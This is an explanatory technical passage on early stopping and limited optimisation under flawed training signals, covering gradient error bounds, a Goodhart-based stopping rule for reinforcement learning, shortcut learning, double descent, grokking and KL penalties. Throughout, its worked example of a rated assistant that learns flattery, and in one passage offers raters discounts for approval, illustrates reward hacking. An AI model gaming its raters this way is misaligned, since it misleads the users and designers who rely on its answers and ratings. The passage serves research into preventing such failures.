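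Exposing the error requires evidence from outside the training process, and that evidence has to bear on the specific error. In another experiment by the same researchers, a simulated search through a five-dimensional space ended with a model that ranked region A above region B, although B was better on average (0.73 against 0.67). Adding ten accurate measurements at random locations changed the ranking in none of 19 runs. Adding one accurate measurement near B changed it in 13 runs, and adding five measurements there changed it in all 19. But the researchers already knew to compare A with B, and their method doesn't find unknown errors.

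The designers of the rated assistant could estimate b in a similar way, by having experts re-rate a sample of answers and comparing the gradient from the experts' ratings with the gradient from the ordinary ones. But they could also use the expert ratings to track the intended loss directly and stop when it rises, which would usually give a better stopping time than the bound. b also has to hold along the whole path, and as training changes the answers, raters start judging answers unlike any that the experts saw. The error on those answers may be much larger.

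### Errors in slow and fast directions

Swapping the toy run's two factors showed that the error's direction matters a great deal, but the bound depends on its size, not its direction. Suppose the intended loss has two weights, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and training takes very small steps from (0, 0).

In the first case, the intended optimum is (1, 0). The signal has an error of 0.05 in the slow direction, which moves its own optimum to (1, 5). The intended loss at training time τ is

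½e^(−2τ) + 0.125·(1 − e^(−0.01τ))²

In the second case, the useful lesson lies in the slow direction and the error in the fast one. The intended optimum is (0, 10), and an error of 0.5 moves the signal's optimum to (0.5, 10). The intended loss is now

0.125·(1 − e^(−τ))² + ½e^(−0.02τ)

Both runs start with an intended loss of 0.5 and end at 0.125:

| Training time | Intended loss, error in the slow direction | Intended loss, error in the fast direction |
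|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.540 |
| 4.6 | 0.0003 | 0.579 |
| 15 | 0.002 | 0.495 |
| 50 | 0.019 | 0.309 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.193 |
| 500 | 0.123 | 0.125 |

When the error is in the slow direction, stopping near time 4.6 removes more than 99.9% of the intended loss. The timing doesn't have to be precise, since stopping anywhere from about 3 to 30 leaves that loss below 0.01. When the error is in the fast direction, the model learns the error almost immediately and then takes a very long time to learn anything useful. Apart from a negligible dip in the loss at the very start, stopping before about time 14 leaves the model worse than no training, and after that, training longer is always better.

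A slow direction amplifies a persistent error but also delays its effect. The error of 0.05 eventually does 0.125 of damage in the slow direction, but would do only 0.00125 in the fast direction. An error in the fast direction would have to be ten times as large to do the same damage eventually.

The stopping-time formula doesn't separate the two cases well. In the first, where b = 0.05 and D = 1, it gives a training time of 14 and an upper bound of 0.12 on the intended loss, but the averaged weights reach a loss of about 0.003. In the second, where b = 0.5 and D = 10, the bound is 12, although the loss without any training is only 0.5.

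A stopping rule based on the observed gradient uses more of the available information. *Stopping Rules for Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Problems with Additive Noise* (Stonyakin, Kuruzov and Polyak, 2022) proposes stopping once the length of that gradient falls to √6 times b, the known size of the error. Until then, the error is small enough relative to the gradient that every step of size 1/M lowers the intended loss. When the rule stops training, the intended loss is within 7b²/μ of its minimum, provided that its excess over that minimum never exceeds ‖∇K‖²/(2μ), a condition that some non-convex losses also meet. In the first case above, the rule stops training at time 2.2 with an intended loss of 0.006, far below the guaranteed bound of 1.75. In the second, it stops training before the first step, which avoids the early harm but also gives up the later gains. Like the formula, the rule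 requires a value for b.

Stonyakin and colleagues also describe a loss that is flat in one direction. If training starts at the optimum and the gradient has a constant error in that direction, the weights move away from their starting point without limit, but the intended loss never changes. This movement could still change the model's behaviour on inputs that the intended loss doesn't cover.

Even when label errors are random, whether early stopping helps can depend on the network's size and depth. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained image classifiers on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars with random labels. Smaller or shallower networks eventually got worse at telling cats from dogs in new images as they memorised the car labels. Larger, deeper convolutional networks did not, and they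 scored best after they had fitted every random label.

They then solved a simpler case exactly, in which a kernel method learns a linear rule from partly random labels. The non-linear part of the kernel lets the model memorise individual examples and, in the limit they study, has no effect on predictions for new ones. A fully trained model moves a fraction s/(s + λ) of the way along a direction of curvature s, which is the ridge formula, with λ set by the ratio of the kernel's non-linear part to its linear part. If this built-in λ is too small, the model needs early stopping, but if it is large enough, test error keeps improving until the model fits every label. At the boundary between these regimes, the fully trained model has lower test error than any kernel in the family stopped early at any point. Random labels are a milder problem than biased ones because they don't favour any particular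 wrong rule, but a developer still can't assume that a noisy signal makes early stopping necessary.

### Policies as points in a polytope

The errors considered so far have had a fixed maximum size. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts repeatedly and collects rewards, it can be more natural to measure the error as the angle between the proxy reward and the true one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) bases a stopping rule on this angle. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper's setting, this means that the true reward first rises and then falls as the system is trained on the proxy.

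The setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action in each state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy's occupancy vector q lists how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, counting later occasions for less. The expected total discounted reward, called the return, is q · r, where r lists the reward for each pair of state and action.

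The occupancy vectors of all policies fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises. Steepest ascent on the proxy reward moves a policy's occupancy vector through this polytope, starting inside and going straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, the true reward must rise along this stretch. When the path reaches a face, it turns and follows the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, and the true reward may fall along this new direction. Each further face turns the path again, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next.

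A version of the rated assistant that makes only one decision is small enough to calculate by hand. It can answer a question plainly, answer with flattery, or evade the question. The designers value these at 1, 0.6 and 0, while raters score them 0.9, 1 and 0. The polytope is the triangle of possible probabilities, and the starting policy picks each style a third of the time, for a true return of 0.53. Steepest ascent on the ratings moves probability from evasion to the other two styles until evasion reaches zero. The assistant then answers plainly 47% of the time and with flattery 53% of the time, and the true return is 0.79. Because raters slightly prefer flattery, the path then follows the triangle's edge until the assistant always flatters, and the true return falls to 0.6.

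This resembles the two-weight example with the error in the slow direction. In both cases, most of the early gains on the training signal are also gains on the intended objective, and training uses up these shared gains first. In the two-weight example they ran out as the fast weight approached its optimum, whereas here a wall blocks them. Without the walls, the angle alone would do little harm. Vasin and colleagues note that if the gradient error is always a fixed fraction (below 1) of the true gradient's length, ordinary gradient descent on a strongly convex loss still reaches the true minimum, only more slowly.

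### The stopping rule and its worst case

Suppose the designers don't know the true reward but are confident that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy p. (The angle ignores any part of a reward that is the same for every policy.) A step from one policy to another can lower some reward within that angle exactly when the step itself makes an angle of more than 90° − θ with the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop at the first policy from which the next step would satisfy

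(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in occupancy) < sin θ · ‖p‖

The left side of the comparison depends only on the proxy and the policies, so only θ has to be supplied separately. The paper's pseudocode reverses this comparison, so code copied from it would never start training. The formal statement of the rule is the one to follow.

For the assistant, the angle between the designers' values and the ratings is 28.6 degrees, and the threshold is 0.37. Proxy return rises by 0.78 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by only 0.07 on the second, so the rule stops training at the turn, where the true return is 0.79. This is the highest true return on the path, though well below the 1 that plain answers would get.

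The rule would also stop there if the designers actually preferred flattery and valued the three styles at 0.6, 1 and 0. Those values are even closer to the ratings, at an angle of 18 degrees. Stopping would then lose 0.19, because further training would have raised the true return from 0.81 to 1. The two situations can't be distinguished using the proxy, and the rule stops training as if the worse one were true.

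Karwowski and colleagues describe the stopping point as worst-case optimal. They state that, as long as the gain per unit of distance keeps falling, no other policy on the path has a higher minimum true return across all rewards of a given size within θ of the proxy. This is true for the triangle but slightly too strong in general. Suppose θ is 45 degrees, and one stretch of training gains 4 units along the proxy while drifting 3 units east. The next stretch gains 2 units and drifts 3 units north. The second stretch fails the test because a reward that penalises northward drift would fall. But that same reward rose by more during the first stretch, so it is still higher than at the start. The lowest possible gain is 1.24 over both stretches and 0.71 over the first alone, so stopping between them does not give the best worst case.

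The method guarantees that no step up to the stopping point has lowered the return under any candidate for the true reward, and that the next step could lower it under at least one. The paper also gives an objective for maximising the worst case directly. It subtracts from the proxy return a penalty that grows with θ and with how far the occupancy vector lies off the proxy's direction. The maximisation is over all policies instead of only those on one path, and any local maximum is also a global one.

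### What the rule saves and what it costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial worlds: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and random processes with up to 512 states. For each, they drew two random rewards, treated one as true, and blended the two in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimized policies for each proxy with increasing strength. This produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

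That percentage depends on the mix of proxies, some of which were almost identical to the true reward. Larger angles tended to go with larger drops, as expected from the geometry, but the correlation was modest (0.29).

The drop never occurred with the stopping rule. The researchers had generated both rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them, which a developer normally can't do. Numerical problems left 320 cases without a result.

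Stopping lost true reward on average in every kind of world, from about 10% in random processes, where the typical loss was close to zero, to about 44% in the grids with a cliff. Some individual runs did better by stopping, by as much as 62%. Among the experiments with a drop, a line fitted to the results suggests that stopping broke even when the drop was about a fifth of the full range of true reward, and lost more than it saved when the drop was smaller. The fit is loose, but it agrees with the researchers' advice to use the rule where avoiding a drop is essential.

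In these experiments, the researchers varied how strongly each policy favoured the proxy over randomness and solved for the policy directly, as an approximation to steepest ascent, so they didn't test training time itself. The rule depends on progress per unit of change in behaviour rather than on a number of steps set in advance. The results support the general idea behind step C, that a limited amount of optimisation can be safe under a wrong signal, but they don't show that ηT is the right way to measure that amount.

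### Where θ and the occupancies would come from

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows θ. Karwowski and colleagues reply that θ should express how accurate the designers believe the proxy is. If the reward model was learned from data, they suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data. If an expensive but trustworthy evaluation exists, such as expert judgement, the designers can use it to estimate θ directly. An overestimate is safe because it only makes the rule stop sooner, but with an underestimate the drop in true reward can, in the worst case, be as bad as with no rule.

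The X-ray example illustrates a weakness in the first suggestion. We can use the amount of data to estimate sampling error, but not to tell whether the raters value the right things. Estimating θ from familiar behaviour has a deeper problem, because proxies often fail when training finds behaviour that was very rare before and for which the proxy is wildly wrong. If the assistant learned to offer raters discounts in exchange for approval, ratings would no longer track quality at all, even though the two had agreed on every answer anyone had checked.

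The theorem covers such cases, because θ compares the rewards over all states and actions, including ones the policy has never tried. But an accurate θ would then be large. If θ is 80 degrees, the rule stops training as soon as the path bends more than 10 degrees away from the proxy, which may happen at the first wall.

The other difficulty is computing the occupancies. A world with 512 states and four actions has 2,048 of them, which a computer can find by solving a system of linear equations. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so there are too many states to list. Karwowski and colleagues suggest two alternatives. One is to run the policy many times and count how often each action is taken in each state, though they concede this may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates. The other is to approximate the solution of the equations.

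A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), avoids the full list. Its method trains a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the current policy's behaviour from a reference policy's, and uses it to estimate the ratio of their occupancies. It then trains the policy against the worst reward compatible with the proxy. This partly addresses the objection about computation, but the method's guarantee includes the error in the estimated ratio.

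Another way to limit optimisation is to limit what the system can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, however little information the designers can convey, some proxy improves on today's performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' law. As with b and θ, the result establishes that a safe level of capability exists, but the designers still have to find that level for their own proxy.

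Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a way to use the stopping rule to decide when to consult experts. Training proceeds until the rule would stop it. The designers then pay experts for more information about the true reward, which gives them a better proxy and a smaller θ, and training resumes until the rule applies again. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the information keeps improving without limit, the process ends at the policy that is best for the true reward. The designers spend no money on expert judgement during the early stretches of training, when every plausible true reward is still rising.

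## Neural networks: what is learned first and what distance in weights shows

The stopping rule for reinforcement learning measures movement in behaviour, whereas the bounds from a training log measure it in weights. Step D, which links the two, holds in a linear model, but whether it holds in a neural network depends on the initial weights.

### Same function, different distance

A network with a single hidden ReLU neuron outputs a·max(0, wx) for a number x. Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing a by the same number doesn't change any output. The weights (a, w) = (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) therefore define the same function, although they are about 99 apart. Raising w by 0.1 increases the outputs of the network at (1, 1) by 10%, but makes those of the network at (100, 0.01) 11 times as large.

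A single training run has less freedom than this. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, use the known fact that gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − w² constant for each ReLU neuron, so a run that starts at (1, 1) never arrives at (100, 0.01). If we know the starting weights w₀, displacement does limit the change in outputs. For a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, a short calculation shows that a displacement of δ changes the output for an input x by at most

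(‖w₀‖·δ + δ²/2)·‖x‖

This bound holds for every input of a given length, whether or not it resembles the training data, as step E requires, but it is very loose. If the hypothetical network with a million weights has one hidden layer and starts with weights of typical size 0.03, ‖w₀‖ is 30. A displacement of 4 then allows the output for an input of length 1 to change by up to 128, while useful outputs are usually of order 1. With more layers, the bound gains more factors of this kind.

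### Very wide networks are nearly linear

Suppose a network has m hidden neurons and divides the sum of their contributions by √m. To change the output by 1, it is enough for each neuron's weights to move by about 1/√m. With 10,000 neurons that is 0.01 each, and the total displacement is about 1 however wide the network is. Such small movements hardly affect which neurons are active for a given input, so the output is almost a linear function of the displacement:

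f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ⟨∇f(x; w₀), w − w₀⟩

Here ∇f lists how much the output changes with each weight. It stays fixed during training and takes the place of the input in a linear model. Theorists call this the lazy regime, or the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. The results for linear models, including step D and the direction-by-direction formula for squared error, also apply in this regime.

The linear approximation to a network improves very slowly with the network's width m. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) analyses networks stopped at a training time equal to a fixed power of n. Its bound on the squared gap between the network and the approximation shrinks like m^(−1/12)·ln m, so halving the bound takes more than 4,000 times as many neurons.

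A network in this regime also can't learn new features, because it only reweights the ones it started with. Boursier and Flammarion note that this can make it generalise poorly. The guarantees are therefore strongest for networks that can't learn features, an ability that accounts for much of the usefulness of neural networks.

### Proofs that stopping early works

Wrong labels were an early test of whether the classical results apply to networks. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) assume that the inputs form tight, well-separated clusters of similar size, and that all inputs in a cluster have the same true label. Their network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, and they train only that layer, on squared error. If the labels are −1 and 1, up to a quarter of those in each cluster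 may be wrong. For well-spread clusters, the network gives the true label to every input in every cluster, including the mislabeled training examples, after a number of steps at most proportional to the number of clusters. The required width lies between the square and the fourth power of the number of clusters, and doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

Spectral filtering explains this too. The network treats inputs in the same cluster almost alike, so the loss is steep in directions that move their outputs together and nearly flat in directions that separate them. Training first brings the outputs for the whole cluster to its average label. If a quarter of the labels in a cluster of 1s have been flipped to −1, the average is 0.5, which is still closer to 1 than to −1. Li and colleagues also prove that fitting opposite labels on two inputs a small distance r apart requires the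 weights to move a distance of at least order 1/r. In this setting, a limit on how far the weights move therefore rules out memorising the wrong labels.

They found the same pattern with handwritten digits. They gave half of the 50,000 training images random labels and trained a network with 4.8 million weights. When they stopped training early, the network assigned the true label to nearly 100% of the training images. After 200 passes through the data, it fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and did much worse on new images.

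The theorem limits the share of wrong labels within each cluster, though it doesn't require them to be random. A flawed training signal can easily break that limit. If raters wrongly approve one answer in five of every kind, the correct ratings still outnumber the wrong ones. But if they approve every flattering reply to a request for advice, the average rating for that cluster is wrong, and the network learns that wrong average first.

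Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, do not assume clustered data and allow any relationship between bounded inputs and yes-or-no labels. They train the hidden layer of a two-layer ReLU network on logistic loss, and show that with enough data, width and training time, the population loss gets arbitrarily close to the lowest that any function could achieve. The predicted probabilities also approach the true ones.

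Ignoring constants, logarithms and the dimension of the inputs, reaching an excess risk of ε takes about 1/ε² examples, and the proof requires a width of 1/ε⁸ if the designer knows the displacement at which to stop, or 1/ε^(40/3) otherwise. For an excess risk of 0.1, these widths are 100 million and about 20 trillion neurons. On noisy data, the run stops well inside the nearly linear region, before the network could fit every label. Ji and colleagues show that with a single input variable and noisy labels, any classifier that fits every training label and isn't too erratic between neighbouring examples stays worse than the best one, however much data it gets. They don't prove that stopping is necessary for networks.

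Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) give a stronger result for linear classifiers in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*. For two Gaussian classes with some flipped labels, and curvatures that fall off quickly and smoothly, gradient descent stopped at the best time reaches the best rate any classifier can. A linear classifier that fits every label can need exponentially more examples to do equally well.

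Outside the nearly linear regime, the case for stopping depends on the network. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) uses approximations from statistical physics to study two-layer networks that learn features. The labels depend on one direction in the input, plus noise, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. If the output weights start small, a network with m neurons finds the right direction in a training time that doesn't depend on m. Its test error then stays roughly constant until a time of order m, when the network begins to fit the noise and loses that direction. Doubling both the width and the data therefore roughly doubles the period in which stopping is safe. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer convolutional network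 follows a similar sequence, fitting all the correctly labelled examples before it starts memorising the mislabelled ones.

Deep networks may not follow this pattern. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová point out that these theories don't explain their experiments with cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars, in which large convolutional networks did best after fitting every random label. The result held when they changed the loss, added image augmentation, let the step size decay, or put the random labels on cats and dogs instead of cars. Even in their solvable kernel model, the benefit of early stopping can be small. For one kernel, it helps only if more than 26% of the labels are random, and the gains they chart above that threshold are around 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

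A single stopping time may also suit some layers better than others. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that later layers are much more sensitive to wrong labels than earlier ones, and that training the earlier layers for longer gave better results.

### What the first steps decide

In networks that start with small weights, training determines a lot before the outputs visibly change. Boursier and Flammarion study two-layer ReLU networks whose initial weights have scale κ, trained with very small steps. At first the outputs are close to zero, so the errors on the training examples are nearly constant, and so is the pull on each neuron. This pull turns the neuron's weight vector at a speed that doesn't depend on κ. The vector's length grows exponentially, but from a tiny starting value, so it takes a time of order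 ln(1/κ) to affect the outputs noticeably. By then, nearly all the active neurons point in one of a few directions determined by the data.

Most of the cases that researchers have worked out completely have only one or two such directions. The theorem covers regression and classification, though its main version excludes data sets on which some neurons could stall between directions. Reducing κ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the length of the phase.

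During this phase, the weights move a very short distance and the outputs hardly change, so someone monitoring either would conclude that little had happened. Yet the alignment can persist for the rest of training and favour simple solutions, and it can also do harm. Boursier and Flammarion construct a simple data set on which the network never reaches the lowest training loss, even with unlimited width and time, because after the alignment no neuron points where one is needed.

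### When the easy feature is a shortcut

Early stopping favours whatever a network learns first. This helps if the network learns the intended patterns first, but the easiest pattern to learn may be a shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the designers care about.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) built a test case from inputs with 100 entries, each −1 or 1. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries are equal, a rule known as XOR. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label in 90% of examples. The other 97 entries are random. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with ten hidden neurons, using SGD with a step size of 0.05 and 5,000 fresh examples per step.

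The third entry, the shortcut, predicts the label by itself, while neither of the first two does, so a network with tiny weights gets a much clearer signal from the shortcut. In the experiment, the shortcut's weights grew exponentially and soon dominated the others. Their growth slowed once the network classified most examples confidently, but those examples then produced little gradient, and the weights for the XOR rule stayed small. A network that uses only the shortcut is right on 90% of examples like those in training and wrong on the rest.

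LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this outcome is typical when the shortcut is almost perfectly reliable. As the number of entries grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and to 0% where it misleads, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. If the shortcut keeps failing on a fixed share of examples, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR too. It keeps the shortcut and develops separate groups of neurons for the two. Stopping early would then preserve the shortcut and prevent the network from learning the intended rule, as in the two-direction example where the error was in the fast direction.

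The same order appears in other settings. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks classifying handwritten digits rapidly learn the digits' colour, which is a shortcut to the label, and shape becomes dominant only later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that nearly linear networks learn the shortcut first when it is both common and strong enough compared with the intended feature.

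The rated assistant could easily face this problem. A few phrases are enough to recognise flattery, while judging whether the evidence supports an answer is much harder. If the flattering answer is also the better-supported one in nine out of ten comparisons, a briefly trained model may have learned little except flattery.

### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

The usual stopping method assumes that the error on held-out data falls and then rises, so that its first minimum is also its lowest. In epoch-wise double descent the error rises for a while and then falls again. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

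This can happen in a linear model with only two directions. Suppose training on the sample leads to a weight of 1.5 in a direction of curvature 1, where the best value is 1, and to the correct weight of 10 in a direction of curvature 0.01. Starting from zero with very small steps, the excess risk falls from 1 to 0.49 at a training time of 1.1, rises to 0.57 at about 4, and then falls to 0.125. Stopping at the first rise would therefore leave nearly four times the excess risk of full training.

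*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) lists similar explanations from earlier research, in which a network learns different features, or trains its different parts, at different speeds. Label noise also seems to matter. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs, averaging ten runs per setting. With at most 2.5% random labels, no version of the network showed double descent. Above that level, the standard and wider versions did, but the narrow ones showed little or none. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), with 20% noisy labels, networks above a certain width went through a second descent, while the test error of narrower ones did not fall again within 4,000 epochs.

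The second descent doesn't bring back everything the network lost. *Forget Me Not* (2025) compared the test images that networks got right at different times and found that those gained in the later phase were often different from those lost during overfitting. Most of the training examples memorised late had correct labels, which suggests that the networks were learning difficult but genuine patterns along with the noise. So neither the early model nor the final one is better on every input, and a designer who cares about a particular kind of input has to test both on it.

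### Generalising long after fitting

Grokking is a more extreme challenge to early stopping. A network fits its training examples almost perfectly while its accuracy on new ones stays near chance, and it begins to generalise only thousands of steps later. Stopping during the plateau would leave a model that had only memorised its examples. Researchers first reported grokking in 2022 on small arithmetic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number.

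In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trace the delay to weight decay, a ridge penalty of strength λ on all the weights. For networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms, they prove that if the features stayed fixed, training would leave a fraction 2λ/(s + 2λ) of the target unfitted in a direction of curvature s, which is the ridge formula with λ doubled. The leftover error is too small to change the predicted training labels, but it keeps acting on the weights and gradually strengthens the features that the task needs.

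In a simplified version of these dynamics, the delay in steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ), so the training time ηT before the network generalises is proportional to 1/λ. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this scaling on an 84 × 90 grid of step sizes η and weight-decay strengths λ, and on a smaller grid with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Above a critical weight-decay strength the network never generalises, and with still more decay it can't even fit the training data. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that some linear models show the same scaling, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the network is learning features.

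Weight decay isn't essential either. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solve a model in which one weak feature determines the label and many irrelevant features can be used to fit the training examples. The weak feature's coefficient is a product of two weights, so it grows slowly from a small start. The model fits the training examples with the irrelevant features in a fixed time, but learns the weak feature in a time inversely proportional to that feature's strength. With 400 examples, 360 irrelevant features and a strength of 0.01, the model reached 95% test accuracy without weight decay, but never reached it with a decay of 0.001.

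Grokking looks sudden partly because people measure test accuracy. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) separated a network's last layer, which turns features into answers, from the layers that produce the features. They found that the features improve steadily long before test accuracy jumps, while the last layer stays fitted to the training examples. Tracking the features could therefore show that a run is still making progress when its test accuracy is flat. Chou and colleagues also re-examined a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits and attributed it to an unusual training set-up that initially made the features worse.

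### Estimating the penalty from a finished run

With so many exceptions, it would be useful to measure what early stopping did in a particular run. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called gradient matching. When training stops, the gradient of the training loss is usually not zero. If the weights nevertheless exactly minimize the training loss plus some penalty, the penalty's gradient must cancel the loss's gradient there. One can therefore choose a family of penalties and find the member whose gradient comes closest to cancelling the loss's gradient.

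In the toy run, the weights after six steps are (0.984, 0.530) and the gradient is (−0.0156, −0.147). For a quadratic penalty with a separate strength for each weight, each strength is the negative of its gradient component divided by the weight. This gives 0.016 and 0.277, exactly the values from Ali and colleagues' formula.

Rudoler and colleagues tested the method on least squares with 1,000 examples, ten weights and 500 steps of gradient descent. The theoretical penalty is a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix with 55 unknown entries, but one finished run gives only ten equations. They recovered the whole matrix to numerical precision by combining ten runs with the same inputs but new true weights and noise. From a single run, they could estimate only one penalty strength per weight. The estimated penalty differed from the theoretical matrix, but training to convergence with the estimate as an explicit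 penalty gave the same weights as the early-stopped run, so different penalties can lead to the same final weights.

They also estimated a single ridge strength at various times during training, and found that it shrank over time and closely matched the theory. But their inputs varied about equally in all ten directions, which makes a single strength more likely to fit well. In the toy run, the best-fitting single strength after six steps is 0.075. Ridge with that strength would give a flattery weight of 1.15, more than twice the actual 0.53.

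Collecting several independent data sets is often impractical, so Rudoler and colleagues also tried resampling examples from one data set and retraining on each resample. This was much less accurate. When the noise in the outcomes had a standard deviation below about 6, the resampled runs were so similar that the estimated matrix was further from the true matrix than a matrix of zeros was.

For deep networks, they tested the method on dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. In digit classifiers with three or five hidden layers, the estimated ridge strength rose with the dropout rate, as theory predicts. They tested early stopping only on least squares, where a formula for the penalty already exists.

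## Measuring drift in behaviour: KL divergence from the starting model

Developers can use KL divergence to measure the change in a model's answers directly, without relying on displacement. For some idealised kinds of training, this makes it possible to prove step D as a theorem with explicit numbers.

### What KL divergence measures

For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs y,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)·ln(P(y)/Q(y))

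To compute the KL divergence of P from Q, we divide each output's probability under P by its probability under Q, take the logarithm, and average over outputs drawn from P. The divergence is in nats if the logarithm is natural.

Suppose the rated assistant flatters in 10% of its answers before training and in 50% afterwards. Flattery is then 5 times as likely and everything else 0.56 times as likely, so the divergence of the trained model from the starting model is 0.5·ln 5 + 0.5·ln 0.56, or 0.51 nats. The reverse divergence, which averages over the starting model's answers, is 0.37 nats. RLHF normally penalises the first divergence, which is what "KL" means below unless stated otherwise. KL is infinite if the trained model ever produces something that the starting model never would.

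A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the KL of a whole text is the expected sum of the KLs at each token. An average of only 0.04 nats per token adds up to about 10 nats over 256 tokens.

### Gradient descent on probabilities

Each step of gradient descent is a compromise. It picks the new weights w that minimise

η⟨∇L̂(w_t), w⟩ + ½‖w − w_t‖²

where the first term favours moving downhill and the second charges for distance from the current weights. Mirror descent keeps the compromise but can use other measures of difference in the second term. When training adjusts probabilities directly, KL is a natural choice, and the method becomes exponentiated gradient descent. Each step multiplies every probability by e^(−η × its gradient entry) and then rescales them all to add up to 1.

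Suppose every output y earns a fixed reward r(y), and let π(y) be the probability of producing it. The training loss is minus the mean reward, so its gradient entry for y is −r(y), which never changes. Each step therefore multiplies π(y) by e^(η·r(y)) before rescaling, and after T steps

π_T(y) = π₀(y)·e^(ηT·r(y)) / Z

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

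Now drop early stopping and maximise the mean reward minus an explicit penalty, λ·KL(π‖π₀). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the solution. With a multiplier ν to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, setting the derivative for each output to zero gives

r(y) − λ(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + ν = 0

so π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/λ). This is the same policy as π_T if λ = 1/(ηT). Paik and colleagues prove that the two methods coincide exactly whenever the loss is linear in the probabilities, as it is here. For least squares, the same choice of λ made early stopping only similar to ridge.

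The formula for π_T also gives an exact relation between quantities that a training log could contain:

KL(π_T‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π_T) = ηT × (gain in mean reward)

So behaviour can't change much in a short time, or without the reward going up. This is the counterpart of the limit that training time and the fall in loss place on squared displacement.

The assistant with three answer styles shows the formula at work. As before, raters score plain answers, flattery and evasion 0.9, 1 and 0, while the designers value them at 1, 0.6 and 0:

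| Training time ηT | Plain | Flattery | Evasion | KL | Mean rating | Designers' value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.633 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.419 | 0.512 | 0.069 | 0.21 | 0.889 | 0.726 |
| 4 | 0.397 | 0.592 | 0.011 | 0.37 | 0.949 | 0.752 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.73 | 0.988 | 0.648 |

The designers' value peaks at a training time of about 3.8. Paik and colleagues have a bound that nearly finds this point. They use it for sampling error, but the proof works for any error. If the ratings differ from the designers' values by at most ε on every output, then π_T falls short of any other policy ρ, by the designers' values, by at most

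KL(ρ‖π₀)/(ηT) + ηT·ε²/2

Here ε is 0.4. If ρ always answers plainly, KL(ρ‖π₀) is ln 3, and the bound is lowest at a training time of 3.7, where it allows a shortfall of 0.59. The true shortfall is 0.25. It is a coincidence that 3.7 is so close to 3.8. As with the earlier stopping formulas, someone has to supply ε.

### Why the match is only approximate for language models

Developers train language models with methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Both methods sample answers from the current model, score them, and adjust the weights to make the better answers more likely. They differ from exponentiated gradient descent in several ways.

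In the exact version, each prompt has its own distribution, so a prompt that never appears in training keeps its old answers. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the model may also be unable to represent the ideal policy.

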